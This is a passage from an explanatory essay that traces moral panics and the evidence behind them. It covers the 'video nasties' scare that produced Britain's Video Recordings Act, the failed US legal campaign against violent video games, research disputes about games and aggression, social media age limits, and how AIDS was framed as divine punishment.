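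Lanning's guide already contained many of the remedies. He wanted trained interviewers to see every possible victim quickly and to record in full who had already questioned the child and what the child had said each time. In large cases, he wanted several interviewers to work separately and report to a supervisor, so that details from one child did not enter the questions put to another. Therapists could advise, but detectives had to stay in charge of the investigative interview, because questions that help a child in therapy may ruin the child's testimony.

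Psychologists meanwhile ran experiments to find out which kinds of question mislead children. The best-known result is the interview protocol that Michael Lamb and colleagues developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and lets the child practise by describing a harmless event. Questions about abuse begin with open invitations such as "tell me what happened", and narrower questions come last. *A Response to "The Legacy of the Witch-Hunt Narrative"*, which is broadly sympathetic to Cheit, sees cause for optimism in the new interviewing research and in joint teams of police, social workers and doctors. It accepts that some of these advances are connected with the scepticism that Cheit deplores.

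There is still no protocol for how parents question their children. NCRJ cites research by Bruck, Ceci and a colleague showing that mothers often misremember their conversations with their children, so a parent can steer a child towards an accusation and sincerely believe the child volunteered it. The McMartin investigation began when police asked some 200 families to question their children themselves.

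## How did the "video nasties" scare produce Britain's film censorship law?

In 1983, the year the McMartin case began, British newspapers were campaigning to protect children from horror films on video cassette, which they called "video nasties". Parliament responded with the Video Recordings Act 1984, a version of which is still in force. Nobody had found any trace of the satanic cults, but shops sold the videos openly, and no censor had to examine them before a child could rent one.

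### Films outside the system

Britain already censored films in cinemas. Critcher, in *Screen Savers*, traces the system to a 1909 law, passed after a series of fires, that required cinemas to have licences. As pressure grew for a government censor, the film industry set up its own, the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC), which began work in 1913. Its certificates were advice to the local authorities that licensed cinemas and did not apply to videocassettes watched at home.

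Home video took off in 1979. The media scholar Julian Petley writes in *Are We Insane?* that the big distributors held back at first because they feared piracy and smaller cinema audiences. Small companies bought the British rights to films for as little as £1,000 and filled the shelves with cheap horror and soft pornography in lurid covers. The Obscene Publications Act covered videos, but until 1982 prosecutors used it mainly against pornography, and it set no age limits. By 1983 about 41% of children had a video recorder at home, compared with 30% of the whole population, according to figures in *Survey of the opinion of child and adolescent psychiatrists*.

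The change was abrupt because the BBFC had been strict. Its head, James Ferman, wrote in 1979 that British audiences never saw the worst of what film-makers produced, because the board routinely cut or rejected films that glorified rape and torture. He thought if such films reached the public, people would demand much tougher action from the police, the courts and Parliament.

### "Ban the Sadist Videos"

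The *Daily Mail* ran the first national story about the dangers of home video on 12 May 1982. Eleven days later *The Sunday Times* became the first national newspaper to use the term "video nasties", in an article that named films including *The Driller Killer*, *Cannibal Holocaust* and *I Spit on Your Grave*. Police then sent several titles to the Director of Public Prosecutions, the official in charge of criminal prosecutions.

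The best-known campaigner was Mary Whitehouse, a conservative Christian who led the National Viewers' and Listeners' Association and spoke of a battle for "the soul of the nation". Religious organisations also condemned the films. Prosecutors brought the first cases that August under a section of the obscenity law that let magistrates destroy the tapes without putting the distributors on trial. Whitehouse called the hearings a "farce" and demanded the Director's resignation, though she admitted she had not seen the videos. The Director announced that future cases would go before juries, which meant distributors could go to prison. Police forces across the country seized thousands of tapes. *Facts you never knew about the 'video nasties'*, on the horror site Dead Northern, reports that officers took the Dolly Parton musical *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas* because of its title.

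The government at first preferred a voluntary scheme of age certificates, like those in cinemas, which the BBFC and the video distributors' association were designing. Ministers did not support a bill from the Labour MP Gareth Wardell that would have banned the supply of adult videos to children. When that bill failed in February 1983, the *Mail* began a campaign called "Ban the Sadist Videos". Whitehouse wrote to every MP in March, and 150 promised to back legislation. The Conservatives promised action in their manifesto for the June election. On 30 June, three weeks after they won, the *Mail* published an editorial headed "Rape of Our Children's Minds", and Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that voluntary regulation was not enough. A Conservative backbencher, Graham Bright, took over a bill that the Home Office had nearly finished. Because it was formally a private member's bill, the government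 did not have to consult the video industry.

In July the Director issued a list of videos that had been the subject of court action and said that his office would recommend prosecuting any dealer who stocked them. Scotland Yard counted 32 "nasties" that summer. BFI's *Vile VHS* describes a list that mixed cannibal films, Nazi exploitation films and very different kinds of horror with an art film, Andrzej Zulawski's *Possession*.

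Newspapers also blamed videos for particular crimes. The *Mail* reported that an 18-year-old had raped two women after watching such films. It mentioned that he habitually sniffed glue, but left out his seven previous convictions and his recent release from a detention centre. In another case, the wife of the rapist Christopher Meah said videos had changed his personality. He had suffered brain damage in a car crash in 1979, and at the time of the rape he had taken drink and drugs and was on bail for two earlier assaults. In January 1984 the *Mirror* quoted a police spokesman who thought that a man attacking ponies "could be affected by video nasties or a new moon".

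On 1 November 1983 Bright showed MPs the most violent scenes, which a senior detective had compiled. Some walked out, and the next day's newspapers reported that MPs were sick with horror. The scenes had been chosen to shock, and Petley suspects that the MPs had rarely watched even an ordinary horror film.

### Counting the children

The most influential statistic in the debate came from the Parliamentary Group Video Enquiry. The Enquiry was not a committee of Parliament, and a minister quoted in Hansard (1987), the official record of debates, called its sponsor "an informal all-party parliamentary group". The Enquiry first met on 27 June 1983 and published a report on 23 November, while Bright's bill was going through the Commons. According to Petley, the main finding was that four in ten children over six had seen a video nasty. The National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future* gives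 the figure as 37% of children under seven, which is a much more alarming claim. The *Mail* chose the headline "Sadism for Six Year Olds".

The Enquiry's researchers got their figures largely by asking children. Barlow and Hill (1985), who edited the book of its findings, report a survey of 6,000 schoolchildren, parents and teachers in England and Wales, and a separate survey of problem families by the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. The second survey took place in December 1983 and January 1984, too late to have supported the November headlines.

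Barratt (1998), in *An investigation into the notion of "parental responsibility"*, a doctoral thesis on children's viewing, calls the Enquiry's method flawed and its interpretation of the data doubtful. The category "video nasty" was poorly defined. Barratt also finds the reasoning circular, because the researchers assumed that the films were harmful and then treated evidence that children had watched them as evidence of harm. School staff and trained helpers gave out the questionnaires, with occasional visits from the researchers. Barratt's own survey of 484 London pupils shows how this could affect the answers. One teacher, trying to be helpful, told a class that a "restricted 18" film meant "rude pornography". More pupils claimed to have seen such a film where a teacher had defined the term, though the numbers were small.

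The psychologist Guy Cumberbatch tested children's honesty more directly. According to Dead Northern's brief account, he interviewed primary school pupils about the latest nasties and included titles he had made up. The children said they had seen those films too. Some may also have watched real ones, but a survey that accepts such answers without checking them will count boasts as viewings.

Some children certainly were watching adult films. *Bedtime horror with video* (TES, December 1982) reported a BBC radio survey in which children as young as nine said they had watched *The Exorcist* and *The Driller Killer*. That survey also relied on children's own accounts, but several studies in the 1990s found that under-age viewing was fairly common, particularly among young teenagers. The Enquiry was probably right that the problem existed, but it had no sound basis for saying how large it was.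 A few newspapers questioned its report at the time, but MPs passed the bill unopposed after a second report in March 1984 had led to the headline "Half of Children See Film Nasties".

### What the Act required

The Video Recordings Act became law in July 1984 and came into force the following year. It gave legal force to the certificates of the BBFC, which soon replaced "Censors" in its name with "Classification". Distributors had to submit every feature film on video, including those already on sale, and the board could demand cuts or refuse a certificate. Documentaries and other non-fiction were exempt unless they dealt with certain subjects. The Act required the board to consider whether a film was suitable for viewing at home, where people could replay a scene out of context, so the test was stricter than the one for cinemas.

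The Act made it a crime to supply a video without a certificate, with a fine of up to £20,000. Supplying a video to a customer below the age on its label also became a crime, with a smaller fine. Petley counts 1,703 convictions under the Act between 1995 and 2007.

The Act regulated shops but not parents, so an adult could legally rent an 18-rated film and show it to a six-year-old. Two MPs, Brian Mawhinney and Ian Twinn, raised this weakness in November 1983. It was serious because the campaign had been about what children watched at home. Barratt suggests that a government committed to individual choice did not want to police the family home.

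### The Bulger murder

The alarm had largely subsided by the early 1990s, as Petley (2013) notes in *'Not Suitable for Home Viewing'*. On 12 February 1993, two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, murdered two-year-old James Bulger on Merseyside. The murder triggered a second campaign.

A jury convicted the boys on 24 November. That day David Alton, a Liberal Democrat MP, tabled a motion about violence on screen (UK Parliament, 1993). Alton wrote that the father of one of the boys had brought home videos "allegedly including" *Child's Play 3*, a horror film about a doll. Three weeks later another MP, Liz Lynne, told the Commons that one of the murderers "had been watching" the film (Hansard, 1993), but nobody had established that he had. The Independent reported that the police who investigated the murder denied there was evidence the film had influenced the boys. TES's *What's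 the damage* adds that a parliamentary inquiry in 1994 found no support for the theory in police reports.

Alton wanted to ban certain videos from homes and make adults liable if they let children watch them. At Easter 1994 a paper by Elizabeth Newson, a professor of child psychology at Nottingham University, gave the proposal expert backing. Newson reasoned that some children had always suffered poverty, neglect and abuse, so something else must be different about recent years, and she identified it as "the easy availability to children of gross images of violence on video". The argument assumes that a rare crime needs a new cause, and it picks out one of many changes in children's lives. Research on media violence could not supply the missing evidence, and a later Birmingham study of young viewers concluded that it could not prove whether video violence caused crime.

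Twenty-five specialists in child health and behaviour endorsed the paper. The Independent's *Child experts link crime to video nasties* presented it as a change of mind by leading psychologists who now thought they had been "naive". The next day, The Independent's *Howard acts to curb video nasties* revealed that Newson had written the paper at Alton's suggestion, to persuade MPs to support his amendment. Petley and Barker (1997), in *A collision course with censorship*, object that few of the signatories were psychologists, that none specialised in the media and that the paper contained no new evidence. Newson had already conceded the last point in a letter to The Independent, *Video nasties*, where she wrote that it was a discussion paper reviewing existing research and that she had sent it to the first three dozen eminent specialists she could think of. She had described her work accurately,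 but newspapers had presented clinicians' endorsement of an argument as a scientific discovery. This left the signatories open to the charge of using their professional standing to support a campaign outside their field.

More than 200 MPs wanted tighter controls. Ferman warned that Alton's wording, which covered anything that might offer children an "inappropriate role model", would outlaw half the titles made since 1970, including *Schindler's List*. Newspapers also found a new folk devil. In 1983 they had blamed the video dealer, whom the *News of the World* called a "get-rich-quick" gangster. Barratt shows that in 1994 commentators on the left and right blamed feckless parents in an "underclass". One *Sunday Times* editorial said that the children most likely to be damaged lived on "sink estates".

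Alton withdrew the amendment after the home secretary, Michael Howard, offered a compromise, which became law later that year. The BBFC now had to pay special regard to any harm that a film's treatment of crime, drugs, violence, horror or sex might cause to viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. It had to consider children likely to see the film whatever its certificate, so it could cut an adult film because of them. Supplying an unclassified video could now lead to two years in prison (Hansard, 1994). The board could also now reconsider old decisions, but it never reclassified *Child's Play 3*, which it had reviewed in 1993 and saw no reason to review again.

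### Twenty-five years without legal force

In August 2009 the government announced that it could not enforce the Video Recordings Act. A 1983 European directive required member states to notify the European Commission of technical regulations that might obstruct trade, then wait three months before bringing them into effect. Britain had never notified the Commission of the Act. Under European case law, this made its provisions unenforceable against individuals, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The culture minister, Barbara Follett, told prosecutors to drop current cases and start no new ones, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions*.

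Ministers notified the Commission on 10 September and waited the three months. The *Video Recordings Act 2010* (2010) then repealed the old provisions and immediately revived them. People convicted under the original law asked the courts to quash their convictions, but UK Human Rights Blog's *Illegal video supply convictions stand despite failure to comply with European law* (2010) reports that these challenges failed.

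In *Another fine mess…*, Petley (2009) blamed the panic for the mistake: "Legislate in haste, repent at leisure." Haste may explain why officials overlooked the directive in 1984, but nobody noticed the mistake when Parliament amended the Act in 1988, 1993 and 1994.

### Panic or sensible repair?

The case that the Act came out of a moral panic is strong. Newspapers misreported crimes, politicians relied on a figure that the Enquiry could not support, and by late 1983 police raids and prosecutions had already driven most of the nasties off the market. Petley says that only Ireland imposed comparable controls in the European Union. He also cites polls suggesting that the public did not share the alarm. In October 1983, 92% of respondents said they had never found a video offensive, and in March 1984, 65% opposed letting the government decide which videos people could watch at home. These polls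 are weaker evidence than Petley suggests, because adults who were happy with their own viewing may still have worried about their children's, and may have supported age limits while opposing government bans.

A law had practical advantages even without the scare. The Conservative MP Timothy Sainsbury pointed out in 1983 that a voluntary scheme could not bind dealers who refused to join it. Some retailers also saw advantages in legislation, since police were raiding shops over films that no authority had classified. In 2010, when no comparable scare was under way, Parliament restored the Act in identical terms. This is some evidence that the system had become useful, although ministers were correcting a legal mistake rather than reconsidering the policy.

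Each reading is right about part of the law. The lack of any age limit justified certificates that shops had to obey, but not the BBFC's power to keep films from adults or the harm test that Parliament added after a murder with no proven connection to any video. The scare also explains the timing. The industry announced its voluntary scheme in April 1983, and Thatcher dismissed that approach eleven weeks later, before anyone could know whether it worked.

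McKenna writes in *Censor* that critics and audiences have since re-evaluated the condemned films and now celebrate many as cult classics. The BBFC re-examined a group of them in the mid-2000s, as an MP who wanted to reform the board told the Commons in 2008. By then the distributor Anchor Bay was using the scare to sell a DVD set called *Box of the Banned*.

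## Why did the campaign against violent video games fail in court?

American campaigners wanted laws against selling the most violent video games to children, roughly like the one Britain had imposed on video cassettes in 1984. Several legislatures passed such laws, but no federal appeal court upheld one. The American Constitution protects entertainment as speech, so a state has to prove that restricting it is necessary, and the psychologists who supported these laws could not provide that proof.

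### From the Senate to California

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on games such as *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's spine. They threatened to impose a government rating system if the industry did not create its own. In 1994 game companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games by age, including M for players of 17 and over. The law did not require shops to follow the labels.

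On 20 April 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado shot dead twelve pupils and a teacher. Both had been keen players of the shooting game *Doom*, and the massacre set off a second round of demands. Arrests of young Americans for violent crime had been falling since the mid-1990s, but this did little to reassure people after Columbine. The New York State Senate held hearings on video game violence that autumn, and a US Senate committee followed in March 2000. The psychologist Craig Anderson gave the committee testimony entitled "Violent video games increase aggression and violence", which the American Psychological Association (APA) later listed among the sources for its *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media*. Also in 2000, the APA and five medical bodies declared that more than 1,000 studies pointed to a causal link between media violence and aggression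 in some children, though they acknowledged that there was less research on games.

Federal courts blocked attempts by Indianapolis, St Louis County, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana to restrict violent games. In 2005, California passed the law later at issue in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, written by Leland Yee, who later became a state senator. It applied to games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being", if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors. The law required these games to carry a label reading "18" and set a fine of up to $1,000 for shops that sold one to a minor. Parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles could still buy the games for a child. The industry sued before the law could take effect and won in two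 lower courts.

### What California had to prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) depended on which of two legal tests applied. In 1968 the Court had let New York ban the sale of sexual magazines to minors. Because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, New York needed only to show that its belief in the harm was not irrational. California borrowed the wording of obscenity law for its video game law, hoping courts would treat it similarly. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that obscenity covers only sexual conduct and that legislatures cannot create new categories of unprotected speech just because they think the speech does more harm than good.

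The Court therefore applied strict scrutiny. The state had to show that it had a compelling interest in solving an actual problem and that the law restricted no more speech than necessary. It also bore the risk of uncertainty, so mixed evidence counted against it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its lawyers asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction, based on competing studies, that such a link existed. That prediction might have been enough under the 1968 test.

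Scalia thought the studies showed at best a correlation with "minuscule real-world effects". In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were about the same size as those of television violence. He had also accepted that researchers found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons, with *Sonic the Hedgehog* (rated suitable for everyone), and even with a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, and it let an aunt or uncle give a child a game that it called dangerous. Scalia therefore concluded that the law did not match the problem it was supposed to solve.

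Justice Scalia's account of the science was partly wrong. He quoted the lower court's view that nearly all the research was correlational, but psychologists had run many experiments that randomly assigned people to play violent or non-violent games. Those experiments could show causation, but for outcomes like how people filled in the missing letters of a word, rather than for violence.

Scalia also listed earlier scares about dime novels, films, radio and comic books. New York's legislature had once voted to ban the sale of some comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed the bill as unconstitutional. This history explains why the Court was suspicious, but earlier false alarms do not show that this one was false. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, made a similar objection. He agreed that the law was invalid, but only because terms such as "deviant" were too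 vague for a shopkeeper to apply. He warned the Court not to assume that a new medium is just another version of one it already knows. He pointed to realistic graphics, motion controls and vests that let players feel blows, and said that playing such games might differ greatly from reading a violent book. He also noted that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, and that the ruling largely removed that threat.

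Two justices would have upheld the law. Clarence Thomas relied on history rather than evidence of harm, arguing that the founding generation would not have recognised a right to speak to children without going through their parents. Stephen Breyer applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. He noted that it did not stop adults from buying the games or children from playing them with a parent's help. He cited experiments, surveys and studies that followed children over time, and listed the research for and against in two appendices. He also asked why a state could stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a picture of a nude woman but not a game in which he tortures and kills her.

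### How a claim reached the Supreme Court

Breyer said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to decide which psychologists were right, so he deferred to the professional associations that had reviewed the research. This is a reasonable approach for a judge, provided that the associations have weighed the evidence themselves.

Breyer quoted a passage from the APA's 2005 resolution, which stated that practising and being rewarded for violence in a game may increase aggression more than watching it on television. For this claim the resolution cited general learning theory and one other source, the psychologist Elizabeth Carll's testimony to the New York hearings after Columbine. In *What's in a Game*, Carll (2006) then told a US Senate subcommittee that the resolution had been one of her initiatives. Her opinion as a witness had become the APA's policy, which Breyer then treated as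 independent expert judgement. He did have better support for the point, including a 2008 experiment that compared playing with watching, but that experiment came three years after the resolution.

More research supported the resolution's other claims, much of it by Anderson and his collaborators. The resolution stated without qualification that exposure to violent games increases aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings and makes people less helpful, and it did not mention researchers who disagreed.

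### Hot sauce and loud noises

Psychologists cannot let volunteers hurt one another, so they measure aggression with substitutes. In the most common method, volunteers believe they are competing against someone to press a button faster. The winner of each round sends the loser a blast of noise, and the researchers treat a louder or longer blast as more aggressive. In another method, the volunteer decides how much hot sauce a stranger must eat. APA Division 46's *The News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee* describes these measures, and others that use ice water, as relatively minor acts of aggression.

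*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) describes a second problem with the noise test, which is that researchers can score it in many ways. They can use the first blast or the average of all the blasts, and can measure volume, duration or a combination. More than 125 papers have used the test, with over 155 different ways of calculating the score. A researcher who tries several can find an effect by chance without intending to mislead anyone.

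*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), a meta-analysis by Anderson and his colleagues, pooled the results of existing studies. Their explanation was the general aggression model, in which repeated exposure to violence makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily and so makes aggressive behaviour more likely. When Joseph Hilgard and colleagues later reanalysed the same data, they found a correlation of 0.21 between playing violent games and aggression in the surveys, which had about 29,000 participants in all. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

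A correlation of 0.21 means that violent play accounts statistically for about 4% of the differences in aggression between people. If a large group of young people were split in half by how much they play violent games, and again by how aggressive they are, about 57 of every 100 heavier players would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 43 of every 100 lighter players. A difference of that size could matter across millions of children, but a parent could predict very little about one child from it. The same figures could also arise without the games causing any aggression, if aggressive children tend to choose violent games.

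Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who became Anderson's most persistent critic, replied with John Kilburn in *Much Ado About Nothing*. They argued that Anderson's team had relied on studies with little connection to serious aggression, and that earlier meta-analyses of outcomes closer to real violence had found little evidence of a link. Hilgard's reanalysis supported part of their case. It found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. These signs were particularly strong among the studies that Anderson's team had rated best.

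Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein designed their study to remove these sources of error. They fixed their methods in advance, and the journal agreed to publish whatever they found. They then surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers named the games they played most, and a coder who did not know the study's purpose looked up the official violence ratings. Parents or other carers reported on the teenagers' behaviour over the past month. The relationship between violent play and aggression was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10.

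That figure somewhat overstates the contrast with 0.21, because Przybylski and Weinstein had first adjusted for how angry, hostile and physically aggressive the teenagers said they generally were. If years of violent games had made some of them more hostile, the adjustment would have hidden part of the effect. Without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, still much smaller than 0.21. The study also shows why choosing the method in advance matters. Teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing games scored higher on aggression, with a correlation of about 0.25, and Przybylski and Weinstein acknowledge that a team looking for a positive result could have based its paper on that correlation.

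The best evidence for Anderson's side comes from studies that follow the same children over time. Scientific American describes a meta-analysis of such studies that counted only overt physical aggression and controlled for how aggressive the children were at the start. Children who played violent games became more aggressive, though one of the researchers called the effect "relatively small".

### The dispute in 2026

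Researchers still disagree about the effects of violent games. In a study published in 2024, David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel questioned Czech children every six months for two years, starting at age 11. They looked at whether the same child became more aggressive or less empathetic after playing more violent games, and found little sign of it. Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman, a long-standing collaborator of Anderson's, reanalysed the data and called these conclusions unwarranted. They argued that such studies catch children "mid-stream", after years of play have already had their effect.

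Lacko, Machackova and Smahel replied in June in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026). They conceded a wording error in four of their hypotheses and said that some results depended on how they scored violent play, although no version consistently supported the general aggression model. They also reported errors in Teng and Bushman's figures. One child had played games with violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis recorded 4.

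Lacko and colleagues' more serious complaint is about the theory. Teng and Bushman's reanalysis found some cases in which violent play preceded lower aggression, the opposite of what the model predicts. If the model can explain increases, decreases and no change, no result could count against it. This is one side's account of a technical dispute, but they are right that the model's defenders should state in advance how large an effect they expect, and at what age. The evidence so far is consistent with a small effect on minor aggression or with none, and it gives no good reason to blame games for shootings.

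### Three resolutions

The APA's position changed more slowly than the research. In 2013, more than 200 academics signed an open letter of protest when the association set up a task force to review the 2005 resolution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does virtual violence provoke real rage*. Ferguson said in Stetson University's *No Link Between Video Games, Violence* that the signatories wanted the association to avoid policy statements that would mislead the public and damage the field.

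The task force reported in 2015. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA study establishes violent games as risk factor for violent behaviour* reports that 12 of 14 newer studies had found a link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, and that the American Psychological Association called the games one risk factor among many. In its resolution, the association now separated aggression from criminal violence and saw consistent evidence of a link only with aggression. Ferguson and colleagues redid the task force's meta-analysis in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, Ferguson said the evidence was "not sufficient" for the 2015 conclusions.

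By then politicians and journalists were citing the 2015 resolution to explain mass shootings. The APA revised it in 2020, and its president, Sandra Shullman, said that blaming violence on games was "not scientifically sound", as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. The APA still affirmed a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes "such as yelling and pushing", as quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*.

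So the basic finding survived, but the APA became much more careful about what followed from it. In 2005 it had urged the industry to reduce all violence in games for children. By 2020 it was mainly warning people not to read too much into the research. Its media psychology division, in which Carll had promoted the first resolution, had gone further. *News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee*, written on the division's behalf by Ferguson, Klisinan and colleagues, advised officials and reporters not to blame acts of violence on games, and added that this was not official APA policy.

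Much of this care was lost in press coverage. The headline on the 2015 story changed "aggressive" to "violent". In 2020 the APA said there was insufficient evidence of a causal link to violence, but the trade press reported that there was no link. *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) criticizes such authoritative statements for muddling public understanding.

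Players had their own reasons to distrust the researchers. In *When the Shot Backfires*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025) gave 1,576 people summaries of research that reported either harm or no effect. People who seldom played violent games moved towards the conclusion they had read. Heavy players still believed that games do not increase aggression. After reading that games were harmful, the heaviest players moved towards believing that games reduce aggression.

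Distrust can distort the research too. *The Game Within the Game* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2024) reports that habitual players appeared less aggressive when the researchers said they hoped to prove that games cause aggression, and the usual correlation between gaming and aggression disappeared. Critics of Anderson's work often point out that flexible methods can create an effect, but studies can also miss an effect when players feel accused.

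### Orben's cycle

By 2020 public anxiety had largely moved from games to smartphones and social media. Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that this happens repeatedly, in four stages.

1. **Panic creation.** People come to believe that a new technology is changing society, usually by harming children, and that they can do little to control it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain credit for taking the worry seriously and leave scientists to find the answer.
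3. **Reinvention of the wheel.** Scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms children in general.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** The research is only reaching more useful questions, such as which children and which content, when a newer technology takes over.

One of Orben's examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Preston compared these children to alcoholics, whereas parents today might be very pleased if their child listened to a radio play.

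Games fit the first stage well but the second less well, because the states passed laws without waiting for scientists to answer. They cited whatever research supported the laws and left judges to decide whether it was good enough. In the third stage, psychologists did ask the same question about games that they had asked about television. But they had a theory that covered both media, the general aggression model, and if its critics are right, it ruled out too little.

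Methods and the protection of children both improved during the fourth stage, so "no progress" is too harsh a description of it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, found that 69% of unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 could buy an M-rated game. By 2009 only about 20% of under-17s could. The industry made this change while states were threatening it with laws and psychologists still disagreed about the harm.

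### Faster evidence

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued for producing evidence faster. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they describe a "negative feedback cycle" in which technology companies underfund research on the safety of their products and obstruct access to data. Independent scientists therefore cannot produce good causal evidence in time, and governments cannot regulate without it, which gives the companies even less reason to pay for research.

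Orben and Matias want researchers to test safer designs and policies while still gathering evidence of harm. Under a system of "minimum viable evidence", panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to start a test. The threshold would fall if a company blocked independent research or hid its own. The public would also report harms to registries, as people already do with polluted rivers.

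California lost Brown because it could not prove causation before it acted. Orben and Matias's lower threshold of evidence would not have satisfied the Supreme Court, but it could justify a trial of parental controls or a change in design. Registries need more caution, because reports of satanic cults multiplied without a single confirmed case. A registry would need investigators to check the reports it received.

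### Age limits for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Unlike California's video game law, it doesn't let parents consent on a child's behalf.

Supporters point out that teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries as smartphones spread. The American psychologist Jean Twenge has made this argument since the late 2010s. Timing alone is weak evidence, but other studies provide stronger evidence. Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health deteriorated after it arrived on their campus. Orben and colleagues reported in 2022 that British girls who used social media more at 11 to 13, and boys who did so at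 14 and 15, were less satisfied with their lives a year later.

Opponents can also cite Orben, who with Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. In 2024 more than 140 academics and other specialists urged the Australian government to drop the ban, arguing that it was too blunt and would remove the platforms' benefits along with their risks.

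These findings conflict less than they seem to. Some children can be harmed at some ages even when the average effect is close to zero, and the Facebook study was about college students, whom Australia's limit does not cover. None of the research tested what happens when a government removes a whole age group from the platforms. Even if the platforms are harmful, a ban may not help, since children may lie about their age or move to services with fewer safeguards.

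American states that want similar limits face the same constitutional obstacle as California did. In August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Australia's government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. That figure measures compliance, not whether the children are sleeping better or feeling less anxious. The age limit began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so researchers can't compare regions with and without it. A staggered start would have made the policy much easier to evaluate.

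## What happened when a real danger was described as divine judgment or apocalypse?

Psychologists could argue for decades about whether video games did any harm, but AIDS was clearly deadly. By 1985 doctors in the United States had reported nearly 12,000 cases, and just under 6,000 of those patients had died, according to the National Library of Medicine's *AIDS, the Surgeon General, and the Politics of Public Health*. The year 2000 computer problem was also real, since a great many programs contained the fault, though people still dispute how much damage it would have done if left unfixed. Some preachers described both as acts of God, but the results were very different.

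### AIDS as punishment

American doctors first noticed AIDS among gay men, and soon afterwards among people who injected drugs. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes how campaigners on the extreme religious right called the disease divine punishment for "sinful" lifestyles. In Gallup polls from 1987 and 1988, 43% to 44% of Americans agreed that AIDS might be God's punishment for immoral sexual behaviour. Among white evangelicals the figure was 60% in 1987, according to the Pew Research Center's *See AIDs as God's Punishment for Immorality*. Gallup also found that 78% wanted people with AIDS to receive compassion, while 60% wanted them to carry a card saying they had the virus, so many people must have wanted both.

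To people who see a disease as punishment for bad conduct, the obvious remedy is to stop the conduct, and advice on doing it more safely looks like encouragement. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Ronald Reagan and his domestic advisers thought that patients had brought AIDS on themselves and needed moral reform more than health information. For four years officials kept the surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on health, from discussing the epidemic, and told journalists not to ask him about it. In late 1986 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, called federal AIDS education "woefully inadequate". The panel's co-chairman, the biologist David Baltimore, thought hostility to gay people was only part of the reason. "There seems to be a phobia about the whole question," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Panel Asks Fivefold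 Rise in AIDS Funds*.

### The Helms amendment

On 14 October 1987 Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, showed the Senate safe-sex comic books published by Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York organisation. Helms said the group had received $674,679 in federal funds but acknowledged that none of it had paid for the comics, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported.

His amendment stopped the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, from funding AIDS education that promoted or encouraged homosexual activity "directly or indirectly". It also required federally funded material to emphasise abstinence outside monogamous marriage, according to *When the Votes Were Counted*, a sympathetic account on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly. The Senate passed it by 94 to 2 and the House by 358 to 47, according to ThinkProgress's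 *Senate Banned Funding To AIDS Programs That 'Promote Homosexuality'*.

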